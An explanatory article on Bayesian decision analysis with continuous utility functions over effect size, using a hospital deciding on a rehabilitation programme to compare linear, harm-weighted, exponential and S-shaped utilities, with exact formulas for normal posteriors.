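# Bayesian decision analysis with a continuous utility function over effect size

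## Choosing an action when the size of an effect is uncertain

Bayesian decision analysis is a method for choosing between actions whose consequences depend on an uncertain quantity. It combines probabilities for the quantity's possible values with a judgement of how good or bad each action would be at each value. When the quantity is the size of an effect, such as the improvement a treatment brings, the judgement can be a smooth curve that assigns a value to every possible size. The best action is the one with the highest average value.

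A hospital must decide whether to adopt a new rehabilitation programme. In a small trial, patients on the programme did better than patients receiving usual care. The true benefit may be larger than the trial's estimate or close to zero, and the programme may even do some harm. The *effect*, written θ, is the unknown difference the programme makes, with positive values for benefit and negative values for harm.

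### Prior and posterior

Before the trial, the hospital's staff already had some idea of which effects were plausible. A *prior distribution* puts that idea into numbers: it gives each possible value of θ a probability before the new data come in. The trial contributes the *likelihood*, which is how probable the observed data would be at each value of θ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one:

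p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

Combining the prior with the data gives the *posterior distribution*, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ. A *credible interval* is a range that contains the true effect with a stated posterior probability, such as 0.90 for a 90% interval. The FDA's draft guidance for industry, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), uses these terms in the same way.

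Suppose the trial's estimate is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.30, and the hospital's prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.60. Each source's weight is proportional to one over its variance, so the trial gets four times the weight of the prior. The posterior mean is 0.48 and its standard deviation is 0.27. With a much vaguer prior, the posterior mean would be close to 0.60. The FDA guidance notes that data often overwhelm vague priors, but also that the prior matters more when the sample is small, which is also when decisions tend to be hard.

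### Utility and expected utility

To choose what to do, the hospital needs the posterior, a list of *actions* (here, adopt the programme or keep usual care) and a *utility function* u(a, θ). The utility function gives a number for how good or bad it would be to have taken action a if the true effect were θ. The *expected utility* of an action is its average utility over the possible values of θ, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

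A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let only three effects be possible: −0.4 with probability 0.2, 0.2 with probability 0.3, and 0.8 with probability 0.5. Usual care has utility 0. A benefit is worth its own size, and the hospital counts a harm at five times its size. Adopting is then worth −2.0, 0.2 or 0.8, and its expected utility is

0.2 × (−2.0) + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.06

The hospital should adopt, though the margin is small. If it had counted harm at six times its size, the total would have been −0.02 and the hospital should have kept usual care. The probability of a benefit is 80% in both cases, so the hospital could not have distinguished them from that probability alone.

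Real effects can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, and the sum becomes an integral:

EU(a) = ∫ u(a, θ) p(θ | data) dθ

The rule is to compute the expected utility of every available action and take the action with the largest value. The tutorial *Utility, Risk, and Decision Theory* (2025) calls this the Bayes action. Engineers often reverse the sign and minimise expected loss instead. In *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis*, Keller, Parent and Pasanisi (2010) consider a light-bulb maker for whom missing a faulty production line may cost far more than a false alarm. They describe the expected-loss integral as a kind of built-in sensitivity analysis, because it includes every possible cost of a decision, weighted by its probability given the data.

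Some accounts attach utility to observable outcomes, such as a patient's recovery, instead of to θ. *Outline of decision analysis*, in the manual for the Bayesian computation program Stan, does this. The two approaches agree if u(a, θ) is the average utility of the outcomes that would follow if θ were the true effect, because then they differ only in the order of integration. This condition matters when θ is an average over people. If a programme raises half its patients' outcomes by 0.5 and lowers the other half's by 0.5, its average effect is zero. But if harm to a patient counts five times as much as an equal benefit, the average utility is −1.0, and a utility function that assigned the programme zero would leave out that harm.

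### Which features of the utility function matter

With two actions, the hospital needs only the difference between them. Define the *net utility* at a given effect size as the utility of acting minus the utility of not acting:

D(θ) = u(act, θ) − u(do not act, θ)

Subtracting one expected utility from the other gives

EU(act) − EU(do not act) = ∫ D(θ) p(θ | data) dθ

The hospital should act when this is positive. Any term that enters both utilities equally cancels, even if it varies with θ, so a decision-maker can work with *regret*, the utility lost by not choosing the action that was in fact best. At each value of θ, regret compares both actions with the same best result, so the action with the smallest expected regret also has the highest expected utility.

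The scale of the utility function is also arbitrary. Replacing u with c·u + k for every action, where c is positive, changes each expected utility to c·EU(a) + k and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. A hospital can therefore measure utility in points, money or years of healthy life, and set the zero anywhere, provided it makes the same change to every action. A constant applied to only one action can change the ranking. In the toy case, subtracting 0.10 from the utility of adopting to cover the cost of staff training lowers its expected utility from 0.06 to −0.04. A hospital that requires a minimum expected net utility before it acts must rescale that minimum along with the utilities.

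The utility scale must preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker facing a 60% chance of rain most prefers being dry without an umbrella, then being dry with one, then getting wet. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, which keep the same order, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

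### Where the method comes from

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to measure those gaps using lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4, or 4 if the other two are set at 1 and 5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet a short list of conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility.

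Unlike someone facing a lottery, a statistician isn't given the probabilities, and for a while the leading theorists declined to get them from a prior. Abraham Wald, who recast statistics as a theory of decisions in the 1940s, made heavy use of Bayesian rules, but only as a mathematical device. Howard Raiffa, who taught Wald's work at Columbia, recalled this in an interview that Fienberg (2008) published as *The Early Statistical Years*. Wald never used a judgement about θ to pick a rule. His aim was to weed out inadmissible rules, meaning those for which some other rule does at least as well for every value of θ and better for at least one.

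In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both a personal probability for each state of the world and a utility for each consequence from seven postulates about preference. In *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1958) described a shift in the central problem of statistics from what to say or believe under uncertainty to what to do, and traced the shift back at least as far as Gauss.

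Robert Schlaifer reached much the same conclusions independently. He had trained as a classical historian, but had to take over the statistics course at Harvard's business school. He read the standard authors, concluded that they had not addressed a manager's main problem, and worked out his own Bayesian theory of decision. Savage (1972) confirmed in the revised edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* that this work was independent. Raiffa joined Schlaifer in 1957. Schlaifer's model problem was how much of a product to stock when demand is unknown, which is very different from testing whether a difference is zero.

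Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) made the theory usable. It gave a general account of conjugate priors, which are families of priors that reduce Bayes' theorem to simple algebra (the four-to-one weighting above is an example). It also set out the standard problem as a tree with four moves: the decision-maker chooses an experiment, chance produces the data, the decision-maker chooses an action a, and chance reveals θ. The expected-utility formula covers the last two moves.

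According to Savage's lecture, R. A. Fisher and George Barnard objected that methods suited to economic problems do not suit science, because the scientific conclusion from given data should be the same for everyone, while the economic one changes with values and opportunities. Savage agreed that a universal summary of the data was worth having, but saw no reason to tie it to a division between science and business. The formula partly accommodates both positions, since researchers can publish what the data show about θ and each hospital can apply its own utility function. Two hospitals with the same posterior may then reach opposite decisions without either being mistaken.

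### Two running examples, and the question

The comparisons below use two normal posteriors for a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation of the outcome among individuals. On a test where individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a standardised difference of 0.20 is three points. In both examples, 0.20 is the *smallest important effect*, below which the decision-maker considers a benefit not worth having. Both come from *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (Hopkins, 2025), a sport science paper that proposes scoring effects in bands.

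| | Imprecise example | Precise example |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.485 | 0.27 |
| 90% credible interval | −0.40 to 1.20 | 0.15 to 1.04 |
| Probability that θ exceeds 0 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Probability that θ exceeds 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

In the precise example, the interval runs from just under the smallest important effect to five times that effect, so the estimate is only relatively precise, but harm is unlikely. In the imprecise example, the mean is twice the smallest important effect, yet the programme has a one in five chance of making patients worse, and about a one in nine chance of making them worse by more than 0.20. The hospital's choice may well depend on how heavily it weighs those harms.

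Many decision procedures don't use a utility curve. According to the FDA guidance, the success criterion in a Bayesian trial is most often a threshold rule, which requires the posterior probability that the effect exceeds some minimum to be above a set level. The guidance also mentions minimising expected loss. If the hospital required a probability of 0.95 that the effect exceeds 0.20, it would reject the programme in both examples. At 0.90 it would adopt the programme only in the precise example, and at 0.60 it would adopt it in both. All three rules treat an effect of 0.21 the same as an effect of 1.20.

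Hopkins keeps the idea of averaging but gives every effect within a band the same score. He does this partly for practical reasons, because someone has to justify the slopes and exponents of a continuous curve, and the integral is awkward to compute openly in a spreadsheet. These difficulties are real, and a simpler rule that nearly always picks the same action might be worth having. To decide whether to replace the curve with a cut-off or a few bands, a decision-maker needs to know in which cases the chosen action would change and how much expected utility would be lost.

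## Assigning a value to each size of effect

Few people have a ready opinion about the value of a standardised difference of 0.40. They find it easier to judge outcomes, such as whether a patient can live at home after rehabilitation. If u(y) is the utility of outcome y, its average at each effect size gives the matching utility function over effects:

ũ(θ) = ∫ u(y) p(y | θ) dy

Here p(y | θ) is the probability of each outcome for patients on the programme if the true effect is θ. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, use this formula to connect the two, and say that decisions more often concern predicted outcomes than the underlying effect. Subtracting the corresponding average for usual care gives the net utility D(θ). From here on, u(θ) means this net utility, so usual care has a utility of zero at every effect size.

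The two functions can have very different shapes. Suppose patients' mobility scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 under usual care or θ under the programme. A patient needs a score above 1 to live at home. If living at home is all that matters, u(y) is a step from 0 to 1, but ũ(θ) is a smooth S-shaped curve. It equals the share of patients above the threshold, Φ(θ − 1), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An effect of 0.60 raises this share from 16% to 34%, while an effect of −0.60 lowers it to 5%, so the benefit raises utility more than an equally large harm lowers it. If the threshold is −1, which 84% of patients already exceed under usual care, the gain is 10 percentage points and the loss is 19. Harm then counts for more because of where patients start, so the analyst doesn't need to give it extra weight.

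Calculating utility from individual responses instead of the average effect can change its sign. Hopkins describes a trial that estimates an average effect of 0.25 to within 0.01, while individual responses vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.50. About 31% of people would get worse. If the decision-maker counts harm five times as much as benefit, applying this factor to the average effect gives a utility of 0.25, but applying it to each person's response gives an expected utility of −0.15. Hopkins applies it to the average, so individual variation does not affect his expected utility, but he advises reconsidering the factor when more than about 20% of people would come to net harm.

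### The main shapes

| Shape | u(θ) | A case it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | θ | A large company making a small change |
| Linear, steeper for harm | θ if θ > 0; kθ if θ < 0 | A treatment that may set patients back |
| Exponential | (1 − e^(−rθ)) / r | A one-off decision with a lot at stake |
| S-shaped | M tanh(θ/s) | An outcome with a floor and a ceiling |
| Any of these minus a fixed cost | b(θ) − C | A programme that costs the same whether or not it works |

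**Linear utility with a cost.** *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing* (Gelman, 2024) describes a company that can adopt an innovation for $10,000. Its prior for the benefit is normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of $100,000. Gelman treats utility as linear in the net gain because these sums are small relative to the company. This is reasonable because a smooth utility curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. The company should adopt if the posterior mean exceeds $10,000. If the experiment's standard error is also $100,000, the posterior mean is half the estimate, so the company should adopt if the estimate exceeds $20,000. An estimate just above that threshold is only about a fifth of its standard error and far from statistically significant.

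In the hospital's case, a cost of C = 0.20 gives u(θ) = θ − 0.20, which equals zero at the smallest important effect. A true effect of 0.10 then counts as a small loss, because the benefit is 0.10 less than the cost.

The simplest way to give harm extra weight is to multiply the slope of the utility function below zero by a harm factor, k. With k = 5, a harm of 0.20 offsets a benefit of 1.00. Hopkins suggests a k of about 3 for a setback that is undesirable but reversible, such as a minor injury, about 5 for one that is major but still reversible, and 7 or more for catastrophic and probably permanent harm, such as the end of a career. He supports the idea with Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, which he calls a feature of rational decision-making. But Kahneman and Tversky were describing how people do choose, so a hospital needs some further reason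 to choose the same way.

Measuring harm from current practice also means that the decision can depend on what a hospital already does. Let the effect be 0.60 or −0.40 with equal probability, and let the harm factor k be 5. For a hospital that provides usual care, adopting the programme has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 2.00 = −0.70. For a hospital that already runs the programme, dropping it brings a gain of 0.40 or a loss of 0.60, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 3.00 = −1.30. Neither hospital switches, although they have the same evidence and the same harm factor. That may be defensible if switching itself does damage, for instance by disrupting care, but that damage is better subtracted separately from the utility of switching. A harm factor derived from u(y), as in the mobility example, avoids the problem because it depends on patients' conditions rather than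 the hospital's current practice.

The **exponential** curve bends gradually instead of having a kink at zero. Its slope is 1 at θ = 0, the value of a benefit never exceeds 1/r, and the badness of a harm grows without limit. A harm of size x is e^(rx) times as bad as a benefit of size x is good. With r = 1, that ratio is 1.2 at x = 0.20, 1.8 at x = 0.60 and 3.3 at x = 1.20, whereas a harm factor is the same at every size. The exponential curve would suit a small firm staking its reserves on a single product, because the firm can absorb a minor loss but may not survive a large one.

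An **S-shaped** utility function, such as M tanh(θ/s), levels off at M for large benefits and −M for large harms, and s sets how quickly it does so. Levelling off makes sense for benefits when patients can't improve beyond full recovery, but it needs more care for harms. With M = 1 and s = 0.5, a harm of 1.0 scores −0.96 and a harm of 2.0 scores −1.00, so the hospital would be almost indifferent between them. As s shrinks, the curve approaches a step, the shape that underlies threshold rules.

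Some decisions are about how much to do, such as what dose to give or how much stock to hold. The loss then usually depends on the gap between the chosen number and the true one, and its shape determines which summary of the distribution to use. According to Kuśmierczyk and colleagues, squared error leads to the mean, absolute error to the median, and a loss that weights overshooting and undershooting differently to another percentile. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (Suzuki, 2020) points out that squared and absolute error make sense only when the action and the unknown quantity share a scale. These standard losses are therefore little help in choosing between adopting and not adopting.

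### The scale of the effect

A utility function that is linear on one scale of effect size can be curved on another. Survival trials often report a hazard ratio, which is the death rate under treatment divided by the death rate under usual care, and analysts usually work with its logarithm. If 200 of every 1,000 patients die within five years under usual care, and the hazard ratio stays constant over that time, the fraction who survive under treatment is 0.8 raised to the power of the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.5 then means 94 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients than under usual care. Halving the ratio again, to 0.25, is an equal step on the log scale but prevents only another 51 deaths. A ratio of 2 means 160 more deaths than under usual care.

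Halving and doubling the death rate are equal steps on the log scale, so a utility function linear in the log hazard ratio would make a doubling exactly as bad as a halving is good. Measured in lives, however, the harm from doubling is 1.7 times the benefit from halving. The value of a given hazard ratio also depends on the *baseline risk*, which is the risk without the treatment. If only 20 patients in 1,000 would have died without it, a hazard ratio of 0.5 saves about 10 lives.

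Suzuki models policies that aim to prevent an event such as renewed civil war, and includes the event's baseline risk. The policy's effect is a shift in the event's log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. A shift of −0.7 reduces a 50% risk to 33%, and a 5% risk to about 2.5%. The policy is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 17% of the event's cost in the first case, or less than about 2.5% in the second. Since both costs are hard to measure, Suzuki proposes reporting the highest ratio of policy cost to event cost at which the policy is still worthwhile.

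Suzuki's model averages the effect sizes and then converts the result to a probability, but the expected-utility rule requires converting each effect size before averaging. If a shift of −2 and no shift are equally likely, and the baseline risk is 50%, Suzuki's order gives a risk of 27%. The correct average is 31%, so the model makes the policy look better than it is.

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, expected utility itself picks out a scale. Jäntgen (2023), in *How to Measure Effect Sizes for Rational Decision Making*, starts from an argument by Jan Sprenger and Jacob Stegenga. Let p₁ be the probability of a good outcome with the treatment and p₀ the probability with the control. Let v be the utility gained if the outcome occurs, and c the treatment's extra cost, including side effects. The treatment is better if

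p₁ − p₀ > c/v

The left side is the *risk difference*, an absolute measure. Using a relative measure such as the *relative risk*, R = p₁/p₀, turns the condition into p₀(R − 1) > c/v, and checking it requires knowing p₀. In Jäntgen's example, R is 1.25 and c/v is 0.1. The treatment is worth taking if the baseline p₀ is 0.5, which makes the left side 0.125, but not if p₀ is 0.3, which makes it 0.075. The relative risk is enough on its own only when the two treatments cost the same, which Jäntgen considers rare.

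When θ is a risk difference and only the event matters, u(θ) is therefore a straight line minus a fixed penalty. Any curvature on a log scale comes from the conversion and does not reflect the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

Jäntgen adds the case of treatments A and B from separate trials, each tested against its own control. The choice depends on the difference between the risks under A and under B, which neither trial reports. This difference can be calculated from either absolute or relative measures if both baselines are known, and from neither if nothing is known about the baselines. If the baselines are equal but unknown, subtracting one risk difference from the other gives the answer, while relative risks may not be enough to settle the choice. With relative risks of 1.25 for A and 1.02 for B and a required difference of 0.15, A is the better choice at a shared baseline of 0.7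 and the worse one at 0.5. Absolute measures are therefore never less informative than relative ones, and are sometimes more informative. Yet researchers often publish only the relative measure. The Heart Protection Study of simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, reported an 18% relative reduction in coronary deaths but not the absolute reduction of 1.2 percentage points.

Jäntgen equates the trial's frequencies with the probabilities for the person deciding, and sets aside which measure carries over better to new patients. Relative measures can carry over better, because a reduction of 1.2 percentage points is impossible for patients whose risk is only 1%, whereas an 18% reduction may still hold for them. A hospital can apply the relative effect to its own patients' baseline risk and then assign a utility to the resulting difference in risk. In the conclusions, Jäntgen accepts relative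 measures accompanied by baseline risks, which allows this approach.

Hopkins prefers a relative scale for risks below 10%. His example is a campaign that halves sudden infant deaths from 0.04% to 0.02%, and he thinks the absolute difference fails to capture this achievement. But that difference is two lives saved for every 10,000 infants, and u(y) should give it a high value because each life matters so much. The ratio doesn't reflect how serious the outcome is, since halving the risk of a rare and harmless rash would also give 0.5.

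### Eliciting a curve

A *standard gamble* measures the utility of a health state, such as limited mobility, with a lottery, much as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. The respondent compares living with limited mobility for certain against a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills. If full health has utility 1 and death has utility 0, the utility of limited mobility is the p at which the respondent is indifferent between the two.

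A *time trade-off* uses years of life instead of a lottery. Someone who would accept eight years in full health in place of ten years with limited mobility gives limited mobility a utility of 0.8. The two methods can give different utilities, because respondents who dislike gambling will demand a higher p in the lottery, and those who care little about the distant future will give up later years more readily in the time trade-off. Both methods produce values of u(y), which the averaging formula turns into a curve over θ.

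Hopkins asks for trade-offs in units of the main effect instead. For a harmful side effect, people state how much of the main benefit they would give up to avoid it. If athletes would give up 0.20 to avoid gut discomfort, and 30% of them get it, the curve drops by 0.06 at every effect size. For cost, people state the minimum benefit that would justify the expense, which depends on who pays. A funding body should consider the average benefit across the population, and an individual should consider their own benefit. Coaches, medical staff and athletes may also value the same injury risk differently, and Hopkins recommends analysing each perspective separately rather than forcing a consensus.

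He makes an exception for side effects such as death, which would lead him to rule out an intervention whatever its benefits. Taken literally, that would rule out most surgery, since anaesthesia carries a small risk of death. Multiplying a very large but finite penalty by the small probability of death allows much the same caution without ruling out every intervention that carries such a risk.

Three questions are enough to fit a simple curve for the rehabilitation programme. It is exponential for benefits, has harm factor k, and subtracts a fixed cost C:

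u(θ) = (1 − e^(−rθ))/r − C for θ ≥ 0, and kθ − C for θ < 0

The hospital's medical director answers as follows.

1. *What is the smallest guaranteed benefit that would justify the cost?* The answer is 0.20.
2. *Two programmes cost the same. One guarantees a benefit of 0.60. The other gives 1.20 with probability p and otherwise does nothing. At what p are they equally good?* The answer is 0.60. A straight line would have required 0.50.
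3. *A free programme will either help by 0.60 or harm by 0.20. What chance of harm would make it no better than usual care?* The answer is one in three.

The cost cancels from the second answer, leaving 1/(1 + e^(−0.6r)) = 0.60, so r = 0.68. Setting u(0.20) to zero then gives C = 0.19. A benefit of 0.60 is worth 0.49 before costs, so the third answer gives ⅔ × 0.49 = ⅓ × 0.20k, and k = 4.9.

| θ | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
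|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(θ) | −2.16 | −1.17 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

A curve with three unknowns can nearly always fit three answers, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. A fourth question can test it, such as what chance of an effect of 2.00 the director would consider as good as a guaranteed 0.60. The curve implies 45%. If the director says 30%, as a straight line would imply, then either the curve bends too much at large effects or one of the answers was careless.

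The harm factor, k, is the least reliable of the three numbers. If the director had answered the third question with one in four, k would be 7.4, and with two in five it would be 3.7. This range spans most of the gap between Hopkins's low-stakes and high-stakes values, yet few people can confidently tell such probabilities apart. Using a range of k in the analysis is therefore safer than using a single value.

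### Killeen's decision theory for science

In *Beyond statistical inference* (2006), the psychologist Peter Killeen applied a utility function over effect size to a different decision, whether a journal should publish a finding. He calculated the expected utility of an effect from the probability of replicating it and the utility assigned to its size. An ordinary significance test is a special case in which replicability has value but effect size does not. Killeen concluded that anyone who uses the conventional cut-off acts as though a false positive does about ten times as much harm as a true positive does good.

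His probability of replication, *p*rep, is the chance that an exact repeat of the experiment would find an effect with the same sign. For two groups of n people each and an observed standardised difference d, it is

*p*rep = Φ(|d| √(n/4))

With 25 people per group and d = 0.40, *p*rep is 0.84. If every effect size was equally likely beforehand, the same data give a probability of 0.92 that the true effect is positive. *p*rep is lower because the replication would have its own sampling error. A result that just reaches significance, with a two-sided p-value of 0.05, has a *p*rep of 0.92. An editor who is indifferent about publishing such a result is in effect treating a failed replication as 11 times as bad as a successful one is good, which agrees with Killeen's figure.

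In *prep Misestimates the Probability of Replication* (2009), Iverson, Lee and Wagenmakers tested *p*rep on simulated experiments whose true effects they knew. In one, the true effect was 0.28 but the observed effect was 0.90. *p*rep was 0.90, but the real chance that a repeat would have the same sign was 0.73. The typical error was 0.22 when most true effects were small and each group had ten people. It was still 0.11 when each group had 100 people and many true effects were larger.

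They traced part of the error to the formula's flat prior, which makes a standardised effect of 50 as plausible as one of 0.5. A normal prior centred on zero removes the bias if its spread matches that of the true effects. In the example with 25 people per group, a prior standard deviation of 0.3 lowers the probability of replication from 0.84 to 0.73. The estimates still vary widely, and Iverson and colleagues attribute this to defining replication as agreement in sign.

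*p*rep was officially used for a time. R Documentation's *p.rep {psych}*, the help page for a function that computes it, describes it as a requirement for articles submitted to the journal *Psychological Science*. But Replication Index's *P-REP (2005-2009)* (2017) observed that psychologists had hardly mentioned it in their later debates about failed replications. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* describes a measure that uses the same arithmetic, Leonhard Held's p-value for intrinsic credibility. Held derived it from a different question, but *p*rep equals one minus half of it. For a mortality finding from the RECOVERY trial with an ordinary p-value of 0.0002, Held's p-value is 0.01, so the probability of a repeat in the same direction is 0.995.

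Killeen's utility function over effect size doesn't depend on *p*rep. An editor who worries about failed replications has some reason to include the sampling error of a future study. A hospital choosing a treatment doesn't, because its patients will experience the true effect θ, not the next trial's estimate of it. Replacing the probability of replication with the posterior distribution of θ removes this sampling error and leaves the ordinary expected-utility integral.

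## Exact formulas when the posterior is normal

If the posterior is normal, the expected utility under most simple utility curves depends only on the posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ. A spreadsheet can then compute it, whereas other posteriors usually need numerical methods. The formulas also show which parts of a utility curve make uncertainty lower a programme's expected utility.

### A straight line and a line with a kink

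If u(θ) = θ − C, the expected utility is μ − C. It doesn't depend on the standard deviation because an effect 0.30 above the mean gains as much utility as an effect 0.30 below it loses. Before subtracting the cost C, the expected utility is 0.40 in the imprecise example and 0.60 in the precise one.

A harm factor k puts a kink in the line at zero. A harm costs its own size plus another k − 1 times its size, so for every θ

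u(θ) = θ − (k − 1) max(−θ, 0)

where max(−θ, 0) is the size of the harm, or zero if there is none. Call its posterior average L, the expected harm. The expected utility is then μ − (k − 1)L.

To find L, write θ = μ + σz, where z has a standard normal distribution. The effect is harmful when z is below −μ/σ, so

L = −∫ (μ + σz) φ(z) dz, from −∞ to −μ/σ
 = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The second line follows because the integral of zφ(z) from −∞ to b is −φ(b).

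In the imprecise example, μ/σ is 0.825, so L = 0.485 × 0.284 − 0.40 × 0.205 = 0.056. With k = 5, the expected utility is 0.40 − 4 × 0.056, or about 0.18. In the precise example, L is 0.0012 and the expected utility is 0.595. A harmful average effect is 16 times as likely in the imprecise example and about three times as large when it occurs, so the expected harm is 45 times as large.

The expected utility reaches zero when k = 1 + μ/L. This break-even value is 8.2 in the imprecise example and nearly 500 in the precise one. If the programme also has a fixed cost of 0.20, the break-even values are 4.6 and over 300. The medical director's third answer could reasonably have put k anywhere from 3.7 to 7.4, so in the imprecise example the decision depends on a number that the director can't state precisely. In the precise example, the hospital would adopt the programme at any plausible k.

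### The exponential curve and the certainty equivalent

For u(θ) = (1 − e^(−rθ))/r, the only difficult part is the average of e^(−rθ). Multiplying e^(−rθ) by the normal density and completing the square gives another normal density, centred at μ − rσ², times a constant. The area under a normal density is one, so the constant is the average:

E[e^(−rθ)] = e^(−rμ + r²σ²/2)

The expected utility is therefore

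EU = (1 − e^(−r(μ − rσ²/2)))/r

which is also the utility of a guaranteed effect of size μ − rσ²/2. This is the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed effect that the decision-maker would consider exactly as good as the uncertain one. With r = 2, it is 0.16 in the imprecise example and 0.53 in the precise one. The imprecise posterior is 1.8 times as wide, but its deduction for uncertainty is 3.2 times as large because the deduction grows with the square of σ.

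In finance, Markov (2025) uses the same formula in *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* to choose investments by mean return minus half the risk aversion times the variance. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues list the formula's general form, −(1/r) log E[e^(−rθ)], as the best single estimate when the loss from overestimating grows exponentially.

A certainty equivalent is on the same scale as the effect, so the hospital can compare it directly with 0.20, the smallest guaranteed benefit that the medical director thought would justify the cost. The certainty equivalent meets this threshold in the precise example but falls just short of it in the imprecise one.

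The director's own curve was exponential for benefits and linear for harms. Its expected utility combines the two calculations, with the exponential average restricted to positive effects:

EU = [Φ(μ/σ) − e^(−rμ + r²σ²/2) Φ(μ/σ − rσ)]/r − kL − C

With the values fitted to the director's answers (r = 0.68, k = 4.9 and C = 0.19), this is 0.28 in the precise example and −0.11 in the imprecise one. The hospital should adopt the programme in the first case and keep usual care in the second.

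### S-shaped curves

The tanh curve has no simple formula for its average, but the cumulative normal curve Φ(θ/s) has nearly the same shape and does have one. Φ(θ/s) is the probability that a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation s falls below θ. Averaging over the posterior gives the probability that this number falls below a θ that is itself random. The difference between the two is normal, with mean μ and variance s² + σ², so

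E[Φ(θ/s)] = Φ(μ/√(s² + σ²))

The curve equals one half at zero effect. Rescaling it to 2Φ(θ/s) − 1 gives a net utility between −1 and 1. With s = 0.5, the expected net utility is 0.43 in the imprecise example and 0.71 in the precise one. If the effects were known to equal the posterior means, the figures would be 0.58 and 0.77. The certainty equivalent is sμ/√(s² + σ²).

| Net utility before costs | Certainty equivalent | Imprecise example | Precise example |
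|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | μ | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Harm factor k = 5 | μ − (k − 1)L, if positive | 0.18 | 0.595 |
| Exponential, r = 2 | μ − rσ²/2 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| S-shaped, s = 0.5 | sμ/√(s² + σ²) | 0.29 | 0.53 |

All four curves clear 0.20 in the precise example, but only the linear and S-shaped curves do in the imprecise one. The S-shaped curve is lenient because it levels off for large harms as well as large benefits. It also treats harms and benefits symmetrically, so its certainty equivalent always has the same sign as the posterior mean. A hospital using this curve would therefore never reject a free programme with a positive mean effect, however wide the posterior.

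### Why only the bends matter

These results follow a general rule, *Jensen's inequality*. If a utility curve bends downwards everywhere (mathematicians call it *concave*), the average of the utility is at most the utility of the average:

E[u(θ)] ≤ u(μ)

This is because the curve never rises above its tangent at μ, so its average is no higher than the tangent's. The tangent's average is its height at μ, which is u(μ). If the curve bends upwards instead, the inequality reverses.

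Uncertainty can therefore make a programme more attractive. In the earlier mobility example, patients need a score above 1 to live at home, so the share who can is Φ(θ − 1). An effect known to be 0.40 would raise this share by 11.6 percentage points. Under the imprecise posterior, which has the same mean, the expected increase is 13.6 points. Most patients start well below the threshold, where the curve bends upwards, so an effect above 0.40 adds more to the share than an effect equally far below 0.40 takes away. If the threshold is −1, which most patients already exceed, the curve bends downwards and uncertainty reduces the expected increase from 7.8 points to 5.5.

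For a smooth curve and a narrow posterior, there is a simple estimate of the size of this adjustment. Expanding u around μ to second order and averaging gives

E[u(θ)] ≈ u(μ) + ½u″(μ)σ²

where u″(μ), the second derivative, measures how sharply the curve bends at the mean. The first-order term disappears because deviations from the mean average to zero. For the exponential curve with r = 2, the approximation gives 0.327 in the precise example, against an exact value of 0.326. In the imprecise example it gives 0.170 when the exact value is 0.140.

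The approximation fails badly for a harm factor. The line is straight at μ = 0.40, so u″(μ) is zero and the approximation returns 0.40 instead of 0.18. All the bending happens at zero, where the approximation doesn't look. An exact version adds up every bend along the curve:

E[u(θ)] = u(μ) + ∫ u″(t) w(t) dt

For a point t below the mean, the weight w(t) is the average amount by which θ falls short of t, counting zero when it doesn't. For a point above the mean, it is the average amount by which θ exceeds t, again counting zero when it doesn't. At the kink, the slope drops by k − 1 and the weight is L, which reproduces the harm-factor formula. The weights are largest at the posterior mean and shrink quickly more than a couple of standard deviations away from it. The precise example's mean is 2.2 standard deviations above the kink, so a fivefold penalty on harm reduces the example's value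 by less than 1%.

### The irrelevance of inference

When net utility is linear, a one-off choice depends only on the posterior mean. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that health services should therefore choose the treatment with the highest mean *net benefit*, the value of the health gained minus the added cost. Whether the difference is statistically significant, or falls outside a Bayesian range of equivalence, should not affect the choice. Claxton argued that following significance or equivalence rules wastes resources or health, and that the spread of net benefit matters only in deciding whether to gather more information.

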